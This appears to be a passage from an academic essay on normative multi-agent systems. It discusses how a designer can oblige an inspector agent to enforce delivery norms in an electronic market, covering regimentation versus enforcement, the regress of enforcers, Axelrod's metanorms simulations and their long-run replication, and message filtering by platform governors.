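An agent can fulfil a duty to try, but the duty needs a standard of effort. If any attempt counted, an inspector could fulfil it by sending one reminder to a seller that never reads its messages. Stit theory is little help in setting the standard, because a sincere attempt differs from a token one partly in its intention, and Belnap and Perloff say that their work refers to intentions as little as possible. A designer could instead list the steps the inspector must take, such as a warning after two rounds and a check after three. This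 would also make the duty easier to verify.

The designer could instead require the inspector to influence sellers in the sense of Lorini and Sartor, by making lateness a bad choice for them. This is possible only if the inspector can impose strong enough sanctions. If the largest fine is 4 and delivering on time costs a seller 5, lateness is still the better choice even when detection is certain. If a seller is honest, the inspector satisfies the definition without doing anything, because the seller's rational choice is to deliver on time anyway. Lorini and Sartor also define strong influence, which excludes cases where the other agent, if rational, would have acted the same way whatever the influencer did. But an inspector could never fulfil a duty to strongly influence honest sellers. A designer who wants effort from the inspector has to specify the effort, because the sellers' behaviour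 is poor evidence of it.

A duty to react is usually the easiest to fulfil because it concerns what the inspector does after the seller has chosen. It can still contain a hidden demand on the seller. The fining norm's goal is that the seller has paid 20, which the inspector can achieve alone if it can deduct the money. If the seller has to transfer the money, the inspector is again obliged to guarantee another agent's act, and the designer should reduce the duty to issuing the fine and, for example, suspending sellers that do not pay.

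Reactions have also caused trouble for logicians. Pigozzi and van der Torre, in the *Journal of Applied Logics* (2017), give an example in which one agent should do as told, a second should sanction the first if it does not, and the second should not sanction it if it does. These rules are sensible, but some formalisations derive a contradiction from them once the first agent disobeys. For the market, the derivation could go like this:

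1. It ought to be that the seller delivers on time.
2. It ought to be that, if the seller delivers on time, the inspector does not fine it.
3. From these two, it ought to be that the inspector does not fine the seller.
4. If the seller is late, it ought to be that the inspector fines it.
5. The seller is late, so it ought to be that the inspector fines it.

The third line takes what ought to happen when everyone complies and applies it to a situation where the seller has already failed to comply. Pigozzi and van der Torre note that the paradox disappears, in a way, once the logic represents time or directs obligations to different agents. If the first line is a duty of the seller only, it cannot combine with the inspector's duty in the second line to produce the third.

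### Blame when the other agent violates anyway

If the inspector has done everything its duty requires and the seller is late all the same, only the seller has violated a norm. The designer can still assign the consequences differently. Aldewereld, Dignum and Vasconcelos (2014), in *Group Norms for Multi-Agent Organisations*, separate three positions that norms for individuals usually combine. The addressees are those to whom the norm applies, the actors are those who have to carry it out, and the "responsibles" are those who take care that it is upheld and can face sanctions if it is not. Some of their examples put the last two positions in different hands:

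| Norm | Who has to act | Who is responsible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Children under 16 must attend school | The children | Their parents |
| A removal company must move the contents of a house, including a piano | A subcontractor | The removal company |
| Every meeting must have public minutes | The secretary | The chairman |

A norm's addressee can be either the agent who has to act or the agent who is responsible. The school norm addresses the children, who have to act, while the removal contract addresses the company, which is responsible. Aldewereld and colleagues also allow a whole group to share responsibility. If one child leaves a worktable dirty, the entire class misses morning break, which gives each child a reason to press the others to clean up.

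Their definition of a responsible agent combines the task of taking care that others comply with liability for what happens if they do not. The market's designer can separate the two by giving the inspector the task of checking and fining, and holding it liable only for failures in that task. Liability for the sellers' lateness makes more sense where the responsible agent has much control over the actor. A removal company picks its subcontractor and can pick another next time, whereas an inspector in an open market has to deal with programs that strangers wrote. Making the inspector pay for every late delivery would also give it a reason not to report them.

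Legal systems sometimes hold one party responsible for what another did. *Legal responsibility for the acts of others* (Smith, Calardo and colleagues, 2014) analyses one such case under the name "reflex responsibility". Other work ties responsibility more closely to what the agent contributed. *A Stit Logic of Responsibility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2022) defines it as a relation between an agent and some circumstances that makes the agent open to blame or praise, within a particular normative system, for its "measure of involvement" in bringing them about. On this definition, an inspector that skipped its checks is more responsible for a late delivery than one that made every check, which has little or no responsibility for it.

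An inspector might also take a bribe and promise a seller that it will not check. In *Influence and Responsibility*, Lorini and Sartor (2015) formalise the responsibility of an agent that causes another's violation and compare it with that of an accomplice in law. The corrupt inspector has broken its own duty and also shares responsibility for the seller's lateness, because its promise made lateness the better choice. But if influence is understood as in the fruit example, an inspector that openly checks only half the deliveries has also influenced the seller to be late. The designer may even have told it to check only half, to save money. To decide whether such an inspector is to blame as an accomplice, one would have to know how many checks its duty required.

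### Obligations, prohibitions and permissions

What an enforcer can do also depends on the kind of norm it has to enforce. It can enforce some prohibitions by blocking the forbidden action, without controlling the agent that attempts it. On the AMELI platform, for example, outside agents communicate only through programs called governors, which filter out illegal messages such as forbidden bids. Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues, who describe AMELI, are therefore too strict when they state that a system can prevent unwanted behaviour only if it has full control over the norm's addressee, and otherwise has to detect violations and respond.

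The same filter cannot send a required message for an agent that fails to send it. For obligations, such as the duty to pay for an item won at auction, each governor keeps a list of what its agent still has to do and checks whether the agent's messages fulfil those obligations. An enforcer that cannot do the required act itself, or force the agent to do it, has to wait until the deadline passes and then react. Obligations therefore need a deadline more than prohibitions do, because without one a seller that has not delivered can always claim that it still will.

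Blocking an act is also not quite the same as making an agent comply with a prohibition. Belnap and Perloff conjecture that an agent forbidden to do something is obliged to refrain from it, and in their theory refraining is something an agent sees to. Madame Bonacieux, who was prevented from keeping her rendezvous, did not refrain from keeping it. If the market rejects every listing for counterfeit goods, no seller violates the ban, but not every seller has chosen to obey it. This matters if other traders later use a clean record to decide whom to trust, because a seller that never had the chance to cheat has given no evidence of whether it would.

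Permissions are harder to enforce because their addressees cannot violate them. Pigozzi and van der Torre include permissive norms among their fifteen challenges for deontic logic. For example, the market might permit buyers to examine goods before paying, such as by previewing a file, and require the inspector to enforce this permission.

The inspector might only have to refrain from punishing buyers who use the permission. This fits standard deontic logic, in which an act is permitted if there is no obligation not to do it. The duty is easy to fulfil because it concerns only the inspector's own conduct. It also gives buyers some protection, since an agent with the power to fine may misuse that power. But it does not stop a seller from locking the file until the buyer has paid.

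To help that buyer, the inspector would have to stop others from obstructing the examination. The market therefore needs another norm that forbids sellers to obstruct it, which the inspector enforces like any other prohibition. The designer has to decide what counts as obstruction. A seller that locks the file clearly obstructs the buyer, but one that never makes a preview may not, unless the rules also oblige sellers to provide one. The buyer's permission does not by itself imply that obligation.

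The permission could also be an exception to a prohibition. Suppose the market forbids buyers to open files they have not paid for, because they could copy them, but makes an exception for buyers who have left a deposit. The inspector must then fine buyers who open files without having paid or left a deposit, and leave the others alone. Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues recommend resolving conflicts between rules and their exceptions before the system runs, since they knew of no efficient way to do so while it was running. They apply this to Dutch rules for police registers, where one article requires the system to log certain automated retrievals of data and another exempts some of them. They merge the two into a single obligation with the exemption among its conditions. The market's prohibition and its exception would merge into this:

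```
FORBIDDEN((buyer DO open(goods))
    IF (NOT(done(payment)) AND NOT(done(deposit))))
```

A merged norm is easy to check but hard to maintain, because it no longer corresponds to the separate articles in the law. For laws that change often, Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues propose storing each exception separately and having a program do the merging.

The ENFORCE notation would let the designer write the inspector's duty as OBLIGED(inspector ENFORCE(PERMITTED(buyer DO examine(goods)))), which fits all three readings. If a seller locks a file and the buyer complains, the inspector has to act only if its duty is to prevent obstruction. If a buyer opens a file without paying or leaving a deposit, the inspector has to act only if the permission is an exception to a ban. A designer who wants the inspector to act in both cases would have to write the ban on obstruction and the ban on opening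 unpaid files as separate norms, each with its own enforcement obligation.

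## Who makes the enforcers enforce?

The inspector can neglect its duty, however carefully the designer words it. It might skip checks to save effort, or let a late seller off because both programs belong to the same owner. The designer could oblige a supervisor to fine the inspector for every late seller it lets off, but this is another enforcement obligation, which the supervisor can also neglect. Adding an auditor for the supervisor would raise the same problem. López y López and colleagues acknowledge that their enforcement norms can form an infinite chain of this kind. The problem also applies to duties to reward, since an inspector that withholds a promised rebate needs someone to correct it.

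The Roman satirist Juvenal asked who would guard the guards that husbands set over their wives, and implied that the guards were no more trustworthy than the wives. In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, the economist Hurwicz (2007) contrasts Juvenal with Plato, whose character Glaucon finds it absurd that a guardian should need a guard. Hurwicz thinks a look at the daily newspapers is enough to refute Glaucon. He cites a 1998 report about court-appointed guardians who dishonestly spent the assets of the people in their care. The courts struggled to oversee these guardians, so watchdog groups and legislative task forces were trying to improve the courts.

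An endless chain would need an infinite number of guardians. Hurwicz adds that even if each guardian watched several others, so that a finite number could cover everyone, they might not have enough capacity. Every real chain therefore ends or loops back on itself, and the designer has to know what will then make the enforcers do their duty.

### Norms that implement norms

Grossi and colleagues describe the chain with a short formula:

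```
Implement(S) = Enforce(S \ Regiment(S))
```

S is the set of norms the designer wants to implement. Regiment(S) contains the norms in S that the designer has made impossible to violate, and the backslash removes them from S. Enforce(X) contains the norms in X plus the check norms and reaction norms that specify how to enforce them.

Suppose the market starts with two norms, a ban on listing counterfeit goods and the delivery norm. The market's software blocks counterfeit listings, so only the delivery norm needs enforcement:

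```
S                = {ban, delivery}
Regiment(S)      = {ban}
S \ Regiment(S)  = {delivery}
Implement(S)     = {delivery, check, fine}
```

The designer had two norms to implement and now has three. The formula yields the empty set only if the designer regiments every norm in S. Grossi and colleagues conclude that otherwise the designer has to apply the formula again to the result.

If the software checks and fines automatically, the second application removes the check norm and the fining norm, leaves the delivery norm, and returns the same three norms as before, so the designer can stop there. If the inspector does the checking and fining and is free to disobey, the second application removes nothing and adds norms for enforcing the duties to check and to fine. The set keeps growing until the designer regiments the latest additions or leaves them unenforced.

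Grossi and colleagues compare three common cases, which in the market would look like this:

| What the designer regiments | Can a seller deliver late? | What follows a late delivery? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The delivery norm itself | No | Does not arise |
| The inspector's checks and fines | Yes | A fine in every case |
| The supervisor's reaction to an inspector that detects a late delivery and does not fine the seller | Yes | A fine only if the inspector detects the lateness and does its duty |

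In the second case, punishment is certain, so a seller delivers late only if lateness is worth more to it than avoiding the fine. In the third case, a seller can also deliver late without being fined. Grossi and colleagues compare this to a driver who breaks the speed limit when the police are not checking. An officer who caught the driver but issued no fine would automatically be sanctioned, which the researchers admit is unrealistic.

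In the third case, whether sellers deliver on time still depends on how many deliveries the inspector chooses to check. Suppose it checks 30% of deliveries at random and recognises every late one among them. It fines every late seller it detects, because the supervisor's reaction to leniency would leave it worse off. Then 30% of late deliveries lead to a fine. The seller from the earlier example loses 5 by being punctual and 8 if it is fined, so it would deliver late. It would do better to be punctual only if the inspector checked more than 62.5% of deliveries, because 5 ÷ 8 = 0.625.

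The inspector also has a reason to check even less. *Monitoring and enforcement as a second-order guidance problem* (Sileno, Boer and van Engers, 2020) points out that monitoring takes people, expertise, attention and time. An inspector that never checks saves all of this, and because it never detects a late delivery, it never risks a sanction for failing to fine one. The 30% could therefore fall to zero without the supervisor reacting. To prevent this, the designer could have the market's software log every check and oblige the supervisor to react when checks are missing.

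### From chess software to a contest committee

Grossi and colleagues use chess to show that the same rules can produce different games. A chess program that accepts only legal moves regiments the rules, so a player cannot move a rook like a bishop even by mistake.

Now suppose the program accepts any move, but an automatic referee detects every illegal one and always reacts. The players have more options than before. A player might deliberately make an illegal move to distract the opponent or send a signal, and accept the referee's reaction.

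In a live contest, the referee has a duty to watch the board and intervene, but may overlook an illegal move or choose to ignore it. The organisers can add a contest committee with a duty to annul any game spoiled by the referee's errors. The committee might also fail in its duty, so nothing strictly guarantees a regular match, but Grossi and colleagues still consider two levels of enforcement reasonable for a chess contest. Because an illegal move may go unnoticed, a player who refrains from making one can earn credit with the opponent, and trust matters in a way it could not in the chess program.

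Regimentation rules out illegal moves, but a system may still need a referee because some norms can't be regimented. Grossi and colleagues regard paying taxes as one example. They also give two main reasons for sometimes leaving a norm open to violation even when a designer could regiment it.

One problem with regimentation is that it can make ordinary activities too complicated. In one example, a postal service requires its deliverers to wait while each customer opens the parcel and confirms that the contents are in good condition. No customer would be left with damaged goods, but every delivery would take longer and customers would always have to be home. The translation market would have the same trouble if it held back each payment until the buyer had read and approved the translation. Buyers would be safer, but sellers of good translations would wait just as long for their money as sellers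 of bad ones. Enforcement instead puts most of the burden on cases where something has gone wrong.

The other reason is that violations, or the possibility of them, can be useful. Grossi and colleagues cite Castelfranchi's argument that violations can serve a society as a whole. They also suggest giving chess players higher reputations the less often they break the rules, and admitting only players with high reputations to tournaments. The chess program could not rank players this way because all its players have perfect records. This is a better argument than the freedom to distract an opponent with illegal moves, which few contest organisers would want to protect. However, it depends on reliable detection, which the automatic referee provides. A careless referee may miss violations, so a clean record would not show that a player had kept to the rules.

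Regimentation is also inflexible, since a program that allows only legal moves has to determine in advance which moves are legal in every situation. That is easier for chess than for a market whose sellers keep offering new kinds of goods. For these reasons, Grossi and colleagues expect most institutions to regiment a few norms and enforce the rest. They consider one level of enforcement enough in electronic institutions, because they assume that the designer programs the enforcers and can therefore rely on them.

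### A last level without an enforcer

According to Grossi and colleagues, the designer can end a chain of separate levels either by regimenting the norms of the last level or by leaving violations at that level unpunished.

Hurwicz gives examples of punishments that need no guards. Some car parks have devices that slash the tyres of anyone who leaves by an unauthorised exit. Some tribes in what is now Washington state used to leave an offender on an island without a boat, too far from the shore to swim. He considers such physical devices perhaps the least important of the factors that make enforcement possible. The car park device works because a car's direction is easy to detect, but it will also slash the tyres of someone escaping a fire. In the island case, somebody still has to take the offender there.

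The market's software could automatically fine an inspector that logged a late delivery but did not fine the seller within a minute. It could less easily detect that an inspector had misjudged the quality of a translation. Automation also moves some of the trust to whoever can change the software. If the supervisor's owner could switch off the automatic fine, enforcement at the last level would depend on the owner.

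The alternative is to leave the last enforcer's violations unpunished. Grossi and colleagues note that a supreme court's rulings are final even if one violates a norm. They accept this for human institutions but not for electronic ones, because they think no designer would tolerate a norm whose violation triggers no reaction. A designer who relies on outside enforcers may have to tolerate such a norm, unless the last enforcer can be automated or answers to someone lower in the chain.

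Whether such a chain works depends on why its members obey. Suppose the inspector, the supervisor and the auditor all follow the "pressured" strategy described earlier, obeying only under threat of punishment, and each knows that the others do too. Nobody punishes the auditor, so it does nothing. The supervisor then ignores the inspector's failures, the inspector has no reason to fine anyone, and the sellers deliver late. Adding a fourth official above the auditor would not help, because nobody would punish that official either. At least one member of the chain must enforce for a reason other than fear of punishment from above.

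Hurwicz calls people who do this "intervenors". They sympathize with the rules, and their ethical standards keep them from corruption. They also have the means to discourage misconduct among lower-level guardians, such as power, money, charisma or public respect. An intervenor at the top can make the rest of the chain work even if everyone below acts only out of fear. Hurwicz thinks that well-functioning societies try to choose their judges and rulers from among such people, who exist but may be rare.

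His evidence is what he calls "casual empiricism", the everyday observation that people and institutions enforce many rules fairly well. This shows that enforcement is possible despite the regress, but not that intervenors are the explanation. Intervenors are also hard to select, because a corrupt candidate has an incentive to imitate an honest one until appointed.

### When enforcers watch each other

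A designer who can't find a trustworthy agent for the top of the chain could try having agents enforce norms on each other in a loop, so that anyone who fails to enforce answers to another member of the group. Hurwicz mentions that Ostrom, Walker and Gardner stress mutual enforcement within a group, whereas the philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought that enforcement required an external sovereign.

Hurwicz argues that a loop does not necessarily enforce itself once it reaches a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. The usual argument that it does considers only the strategies that the rules allow. An inspector may have nothing to gain by checking sellers in a different order, but may still gain by taking a bribe. Hurwicz therefore distinguishes the legal game from the "true game", which includes every feasible strategy, legal or illegal, and its actual consequences.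 Enforcement succeeds if the consequences in the true game make illegal strategies less attractive than legal ones.

A strong version of this test requires every illegal strategy to be worse for a player than some legal one, whatever the other players do. Hurwicz considers this too demanding, because a normally law-abiding player may do better by breaking the rules if everyone else is breaking them. This matters especially for loops, because the same loop can keep a norm in force or leave it unenforced. If all the other traders punish those who neglect enforcement, a trader has good reason to enforce, but if none of them do, enforcing takes effort and brings no benefit.

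The political scientist Robert Axelrod simulated such a loop on a computer in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986). In *Appearances Can Be Deceiving* (2005), Galan and Izquierdo rebuilt the simulation from his description, ran it for much longer and varied its assumptions.

Axelrod started with a "norms game" for 20 agents. In each round, every agent has one chance to defect, which in the market could mean delivering late. For each chance, the program draws a number S between 0 and 1, the probability that any given other agent will see the defection. The agent knows S and defects if its boldness is greater than S. Any agent that sees the defection punishes it with a probability equal to its own vengefulness. Boldness and vengefulness can each take eight values, evenly spaced from 0 to 1.

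| Event | Payoff to the agent that acts | Payoff to others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An agent defects | 3 | −1 to each of the other 19 |
| An agent punishes a defector | −2 | −9 to the defector |

After four rounds, a new generation replaces the old one. Agents whose payoffs are at least one standard deviation above the average leave two offspring, those at least one standard deviation below it leave none, and the rest leave one. Offspring inherit their parent's strategy, apart from occasional random mutations.

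Every agent in this game is subject to the norm and can enforce it, but none has to enforce it. An agent that punishes a defector bears the loss from enforcement alone, while the whole group benefits if there are fewer defections. Punishing a single defector can still put the punisher ahead in the competition for offspring, since it loses 2 and the defector loses 9. But if many agents defect, an agent that punishes them all can lose more than the 9 that each of them loses. Vengeful agents then leave fewer offspring, and bold agents spread once few others punish them.

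Axelrod ran the norms game five times for 100 generations each and got three different kinds of outcome. He concluded that the population should spend most of its time with high boldness and low vengefulness, a state in which the norm has collapsed. Galan and Izquierdo ran the game 1,000 times for up to a million generations, and their results supported his conclusion.

Axelrod then added a metanorm, which requires agents to punish those who see a defection and don't punish it. Each of the other 18 agents notices such a failure with probability S, the same as for the defection itself. The punisher loses 2 and the punished agent loses 9, as in ordinary punishment. The norm became established in all five runs, again of 100 generations each. Axelrod argued that metanorms can prevent defections if the initial conditions are favourable enough.

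### How robust is the metanorm?

Galan and Izquierdo also ran this game 1,000 times for up to a million generations. After 100 generations the norm was almost always established, as Axelrod had found, but it usually collapsed as the runs continued. Initial conditions make no difference in the long run, because mutations can take the population from any combination of strategies to any other.

They used a simplified mathematical version of the game to find its stable states, in which a single agent that changes its strategy does worse than the rest. There are two. In one, the norm has collapsed, with boldness at 1 and vengefulness at 0. In the other, vengefulness is at 1 and boldness is at 4/169, or about 0.024. That fraction follows from the payoffs. What counts for reproduction is how well an agent does compared with the others, so the calculation concerns the defector's lead over another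 agent when everyone punishes whatever they see:

```
Lead gained by defecting:                    3 + 1 = 4
Lead lost if all 19 others see and punish:   19 × 9 − 2 = 169
Expected change in the lead:                 4 − 169 × S
```

The 2 is subtracted because punishing lowers the punisher's own payoff by that amount. An agent gains by defecting only if S is below 4/169, so in this state agents defect only when almost nobody is likely to see them.

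This near-perfect obedience makes the state fragile. If agents defect only when they are very unlikely to be seen, an agent that sees a defection and ignores it is also very unlikely to be seen. Since punishing lowers an agent's payoff by 2, forgiving agents gain a small advantage. Often nobody defects, and then vengefulness doesn't affect anyone's payoff and can drift at random from one generation to the next. By the time somebody defects again, too few agents may be willing to punish. Boldness then raises an agent's payoff, and the norm collapses.

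Galan and Izquierdo varied several of Axelrod's assumptions, one at a time, in further sets of 1,000 runs of up to 200,000 generations:

| Change to the metanorms game | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Mutation rate of 0.001 instead of 0.01 | The norm collapses much sooner, and the collapse is more lasting |
| Cost and severity of punishing non-punishers divided by ten | The norm collapses quickly and does not recover |
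| Payoff for defecting raised from 3 to 10 | The norm is established in almost all runs |
| Parents chosen by comparing random pairs of agents | The norm collapses quickly, and in the long run almost certainly |

A lower mutation rate speeds up the collapse because mutations normally produce a few bold agents, whose defections give the others a reason to stay vengeful. With fewer mutations, vengefulness can drift further between defections. Choosing parents from random pairs has a similar effect because it adds randomness to each generation.

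The second change reduces the penalties for failing to punish. With Axelrod's payoffs, an agent can gain 3 by defecting in a round and lose up to 171 if everyone punishes it. An agent that ignores the defections of all the others can lose up to 3,078, since 18 agents might punish it for each of 19 failures. Galan and Izquierdo find their reduced penalties more realistic and cite a remark by Yamagishi and Takahashi that people may grumble at someone who comes late to a meeting, but seldom at colleagues who fail to complain about it. That would depend on the group, and a designer who controls the rules of a market could set the penalties high. But the result shows that the metanorm worked in Axelrod's runs partly because agents could lose so much by failing to punish.

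Most surprisingly, a higher payoff for defecting keeps vengefulness high. It raises the boldness of the stable state from 4/169 to 11/169, so agents defect slightly more often and when others are more likely to see them. Agents who ignore a defection are then more likely to be punished themselves. Reducing the punishment for defectors has much the same effect. If this carries over to the market, traders who rarely encounter late deliveries may lose the habit of reacting to them. The designer could stage a few late deliveries to test the traders, much as organisations hold fire drills.

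How much the long run matters is debatable. Galan and Izquierdo acknowledge that a society may change too quickly for the eventual behaviour of a fixed model to be relevant. They reply that Axelrod's model does not specify how much real time a generation represents, and that only long runs can show whether metanorms prevent a collapse or merely delay it. A designer who needs a market to last 100 generations could still be satisfied with Axelrod's result, provided the market otherwise resembled his model. Galan and Izquierdo do not present their work as a criticism of Axelrod, who lacked the computing power for such tests in 1986. In *Establishing norms with metanorms in distributed computational systems*, Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues (2015) returned to the model as a way to establish cooperation in systems without a central authority, and examined when norms emerge and collapse.

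Axelrod's game does not fully remove the regress either, since no agent faces punishment for failing to punish a non-punisher. The game avoids the problem by giving each agent a single level of vengefulness toward both defectors and non-punishers. An agent therefore cannot reliably punish late sellers without also punishing traders who let them off. Galan and Izquierdo think that without this link the norm would be unlikely to last, since agents that obeyed it but left the enforcement to others would do better. In a market of programs written by strangers, a program could punish defectors but not non-punishers.

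The game also assumes that every agent may observe every other. A more problematic assumption is that an agent that punishes a non-punisher knows that the non-punisher saw the defection. A trader in the market would have to know that a colleague had noticed a late delivery and let it pass. If traders can claim that they noticed nothing, the metanorm is hard to apply, and punishing them anyway would penalise honest oversights.

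### Specialists under community control

The market might combine an inspector with a loop. Traders would leave late sellers to the inspector and respond together only if the inspector failed in its duty. *Sustaining Cooperation* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2015) uses a mathematical model to compare enforcement by specialists with enforcement by the community. The specialists can use coercive punishments, but punishing leaves them worse off, so they need incentives to do it, just as ordinary agents need incentives to cooperate with each other.

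Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that if specialists' punishments are effective enough, cooperation is best sustained when only specialists punish an ordinary agent's violation, and only once. The community at least partly keeps the specialists to their duty. If the specialists' punishments are ineffective, the best arrangement also uses the community to punish ordinary agents. Acemoglu and Wolitzky therefore predict that societies with more advanced enforcement technology should rely on specialists, and less advanced ones on the community.

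In the market, the community would usually punish offenders with a boycott. But boycotting a late seller also deprives buyers of its goods, while a fine lets trade continue, so fines make sense for sellers if the inspector can collect them. Traders could reserve the boycott for the inspector, refusing to pay its fees if it neglects its duty.

Whether that threat works depends on what the inspector stands to lose. Suppose it costs the inspector 2 to fine a seller, and it earns a profit of 0.5 per round from the traders' fees. It values a profit one round later at 90% of the same profit now. If the traders would stop paying for good after a missed fine, the inspector compares the cost of 2 with the value of all its future profits:

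```
0.5 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + ...) = 0.5 × 9 = 4.5
```

The inspector does better to impose the fine. But if the traders notice only one in three of its failures to fine, its expected loss from each failure falls to 1.5, and it does better to let the seller off. The threat of a boycott therefore works only if the inspector's fees are valuable enough, it cares enough about the future, and the traders are likely to notice its failures. The traders must also be willing to carry out the boycott, even though it could leave them without an inspector for a while.

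This loop requires less observation than Axelrod's. The inspector watches the sellers and the traders watch the inspector, but traders need not know what other traders have seen. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's results hold when everyone can observe all actions and under several kinds of private monitoring, where agents have different information. A public list of fines would help the traders, because a buyer whose goods came late could check whether the inspector had fined the seller.

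Elections are another way a community can control its enforcers. Hurwicz argues, starting from a law that protects citizens from others' dangerous behaviour, that elective office can help even in a society without intervenors. In the market, the buyers could elect the supervisor, who could replace the inspector. A supervisor who wanted to stay in office would then have a reason to make sure the inspector fined late sellers, even without caring about the delivery norm. The chain would lead from the sellers through the inspector and the supervisor to the buyers, whom the norm protects.

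This works only if buyers know how well the supervisor performs and bother to vote accordingly, though they need not be especially honest. They must also benefit from the duty being enforced. If the inspector must also protect sellers against false complaints, buyers have little reason to vote out a supervisor who lets the inspector neglect that duty. The designer would have to give sellers a vote too, or enforce that duty another way.

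## What does a designer gain by building its own enforcers?

Supervisors, boycotts and elections are ways to correct an inspector that neglects its duty. A designer who writes the inspector's program can try to do without them, because that inspector has no outside owner who wants to protect certain sellers, and it gains nothing by skipping a check unless the designer has given it a reason to save effort.

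### The case for a single level of enforcement

Grossi and colleagues rely on this kind of control when they argue that electronic institutions need only one level of enforcement. They expect the designer to program the enforcing agents explicitly, so they assume that these agents will act in perfect accordance with the institution's principles. A live chess contest may need a committee to correct the referee, but they consider an unreliable referee unrealistic where the designer can program a proper one. The designer then has two options. One is to regiment every norm. The other is to leave some norms open to violation and regiment their enforcement:

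```
Regiment(Enforce(S \ Regiment(S)))
```

The seller from the earlier examples loses 5 by being punctual and 8 if it is fined. An inspector that notices four late deliveries in five keeps this seller punctual if it fines every late seller it notices, but not if it lets half of them off. A loyal inspector spares the designer from having to make up for such leniency by raising the harm done by the fine from 8 to more than 12.5 or by paying for a supervisor.

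The designer can also read the program and test it on invented sales before the market opens. It has less information about an outside inspector, because it can observe only the inspector's behavior. On busy days the market can run three copies of the program, all applying the same rules.

Grossi and colleagues limit their argument in two footnotes. In one, they say human institutions cannot make the same assumption because they always outsource enforcement to people they did not program, such as police officers, whose goals and beliefs they cannot access. They think this is why human institutions usually have many levels of enforcement. In the other, they say their assumptions depend on the state of the technology and may one day be obsolete, since electronic institutions might hire external agents to enforce norms.

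The argument therefore depends on who controls the enforcer. Even an electronic market has the same problem as a state with a police force if it hires an auditing firm's program. The designer has to apply the implementation formula again and decide what happens when the hired inspector does not fine a late seller.

The 2004 guidelines by Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues describe services, such as alarms and clock signals, that a platform should offer to any agent that enforces norms, but they give no separate advice for internal and external enforcers. They do assume that an institution can neither see nor control the internal state of external agents, so it cannot remove a forbidden action from such an agent's goals or add a required one to its intentions. Under the guidelines, the choice between preventing violations and reacting to them also depends on how much control the institution has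 over a norm's addressee. For the different kinds of addressee, the guidelines refer readers to another of the group's papers, *Implementing Norms in Multiagent Systems* (2004).

An enforcer is also subject to norms, so the same principle applies to an inspector. A designer that writes its own inspector can prevent neglect by giving the program no way to skip a fine, whereas a designer that hires one has to detect neglect and respond to it.

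### From a norm to a goal

To write such an inspector, the designer has to turn the enforcement obligation into instructions a program will carry out. *Operationalisation of Norms for Electronic Institutions* (Aldewereld, Dignum and colleagues, 2007) describes one way to do this. Agents in this design act by sending messages, and the platform records each message with its sender, receiver and time. Internal agents enforce the norms using two types of rule.

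An integrity constraint describes a situation that should not occur, and the platform marks a violation when the record matches one. A dialogical constraint, which is part of the enforcer's own program, requires certain messages to follow others. In the paper's example, smoking is illegal, and whenever an agent smokes, an enforcer must reduce that agent's credit by 50. Aldewereld and colleagues call this an "obligation to enforce".

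In simplified notation, the market's rules for a seller S would be:

```
Integrity constraint, in the platform:
   buyer paid S at time T  ∧  no delivery by T + 3 rounds
      ⇒  violation

Dialogical constraint, in the inspector:
   buyer paid S at time T  ∧  no delivery by T + 3 rounds
      ⇒  the inspector takes 20 from S's credit
```

A late delivery then leads to a fine in four steps:

1. **Event.** The platform records a payment in round one and no delivery by the end of round four.
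2. **Violation.** The integrity constraint matches this record, and the platform adds a violation mark.
3. **Goal.** The dialogical constraint also matches, which creates an obligation to fine the seller. The inspector adopts the fine as a goal.
4. **Plan.** The inspector sends the message that takes 20 from the seller's credit.

An internal enforcer differs from other agents mainly in the third step. The autonomous agents that López y López and colleagues describe would first compare the fining norm with their other goals, and might decide to ignore it. The designer can leave that comparison out of the inspector. Aldewereld and colleagues also show how to translate norms from the López y López framework into their own two types of rule.

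The two market rules have identical left-hand sides, and this duplication can cause errors. The violation mark does not record who broke which norm, so the inspector has to match the facts itself. If the designer extended the deadline to five rounds in the platform but forgot to change the inspector, the inspector would follow its program correctly and still fine sellers that had done nothing wrong.

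Translating the norm into recorded events can introduce errors too. Aldewereld and colleagues note that human laws contain vague concepts that a designer has to connect to concrete ones. An auction house might require participants to identify themselves, and its designer might interpret this as giving the manager a certificate to check. In the market, "delivering the translation" might become "a file arrives in the buyer's folder". A seller could satisfy this version of the norm with an empty file, and the inspector would find no violation.

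Aldewereld and colleagues say that internal agents should be designed to follow the norms, but they point out that a designer can also write an integrity constraint for the case where a violation has occurred and the enforcer has not punished it. Such constraints would make whole chains of enforcement possible, though they do not explore these. Even a designer who trusts the enforcer might want one such constraint, because a program designed to follow the norms can still crash. The constraint would need a deadline. The smoking rule requires only that the enforcer reduce the credit at some later time, so no one could ever show that an enforcer had broken the rule by failing to act.

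### Filtering actions before they take effect

The governors on the AMELI platform, which filter the messages of outside agents, are also controlled agents. The designer draws each type of conversation as a graph, where the nodes are stages and the arrows are the messages that lead from one stage to the next. A governor forwards a message only if it matches an arrow leaving the current stage.

Suppose the market's graph has arrows for delivering the goods and reporting a delay after the buyer has paid, but none for asking for more money. If a seller then tried to raise its price, the governor would not forward the message, so no violation would occur and there would be nobody to fine. Grossi and colleagues regard governors as an excellent example of full regimentation.

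A governor has to judge each message before anyone receives it, so its mistakes can be harder to correct than an inspector's. If the inspector fines a punctual seller, the market can refund the money. But the designer may not have thought of every useful message, such as an offer to split a long translation into two deliveries. If the graph lacks an arrow for that offer, the governor will block it every time, and the buyer may never learn of it.

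Aldewereld and colleagues think that enforcing norms only through fixed protocols severely limits the agents' autonomy. They propose adding the interpreter for their two types of rule to the governors. A governor could then let through some messages that break a norm, note the violation, and create an obligation for an enforcer to respond.

Filtering can also make sanctions easier to collect. A buyer that wins an auction might disconnect without paying, and a fine does little against an agent that has left. Aldewereld and colleagues suggest requiring a deposit from every agent on entry. The institution can use the deposit to pay for the item if the buyer disappears, and returns it to agents that leave without breaking any norm. Grossi and colleagues mention agents that authorise the institution, on entry, to make payments on their behalf. With either arrangement, the market's inspector could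 achieve the goal "the seller has paid a fine of 20" without the seller's help.

### What a loyal inspector cannot see

Even a loyal inspector can fine only the violations it knows about. Criado and Such (2015), in *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability*, give two reasons a monitor may miss some. Observation can be expensive, which is why traffic authorities install only a few speed cameras. Illegal acts may also take place outside the institution. For instance, the authorities cannot watch black-market deals but may detect the money laundering that follows.

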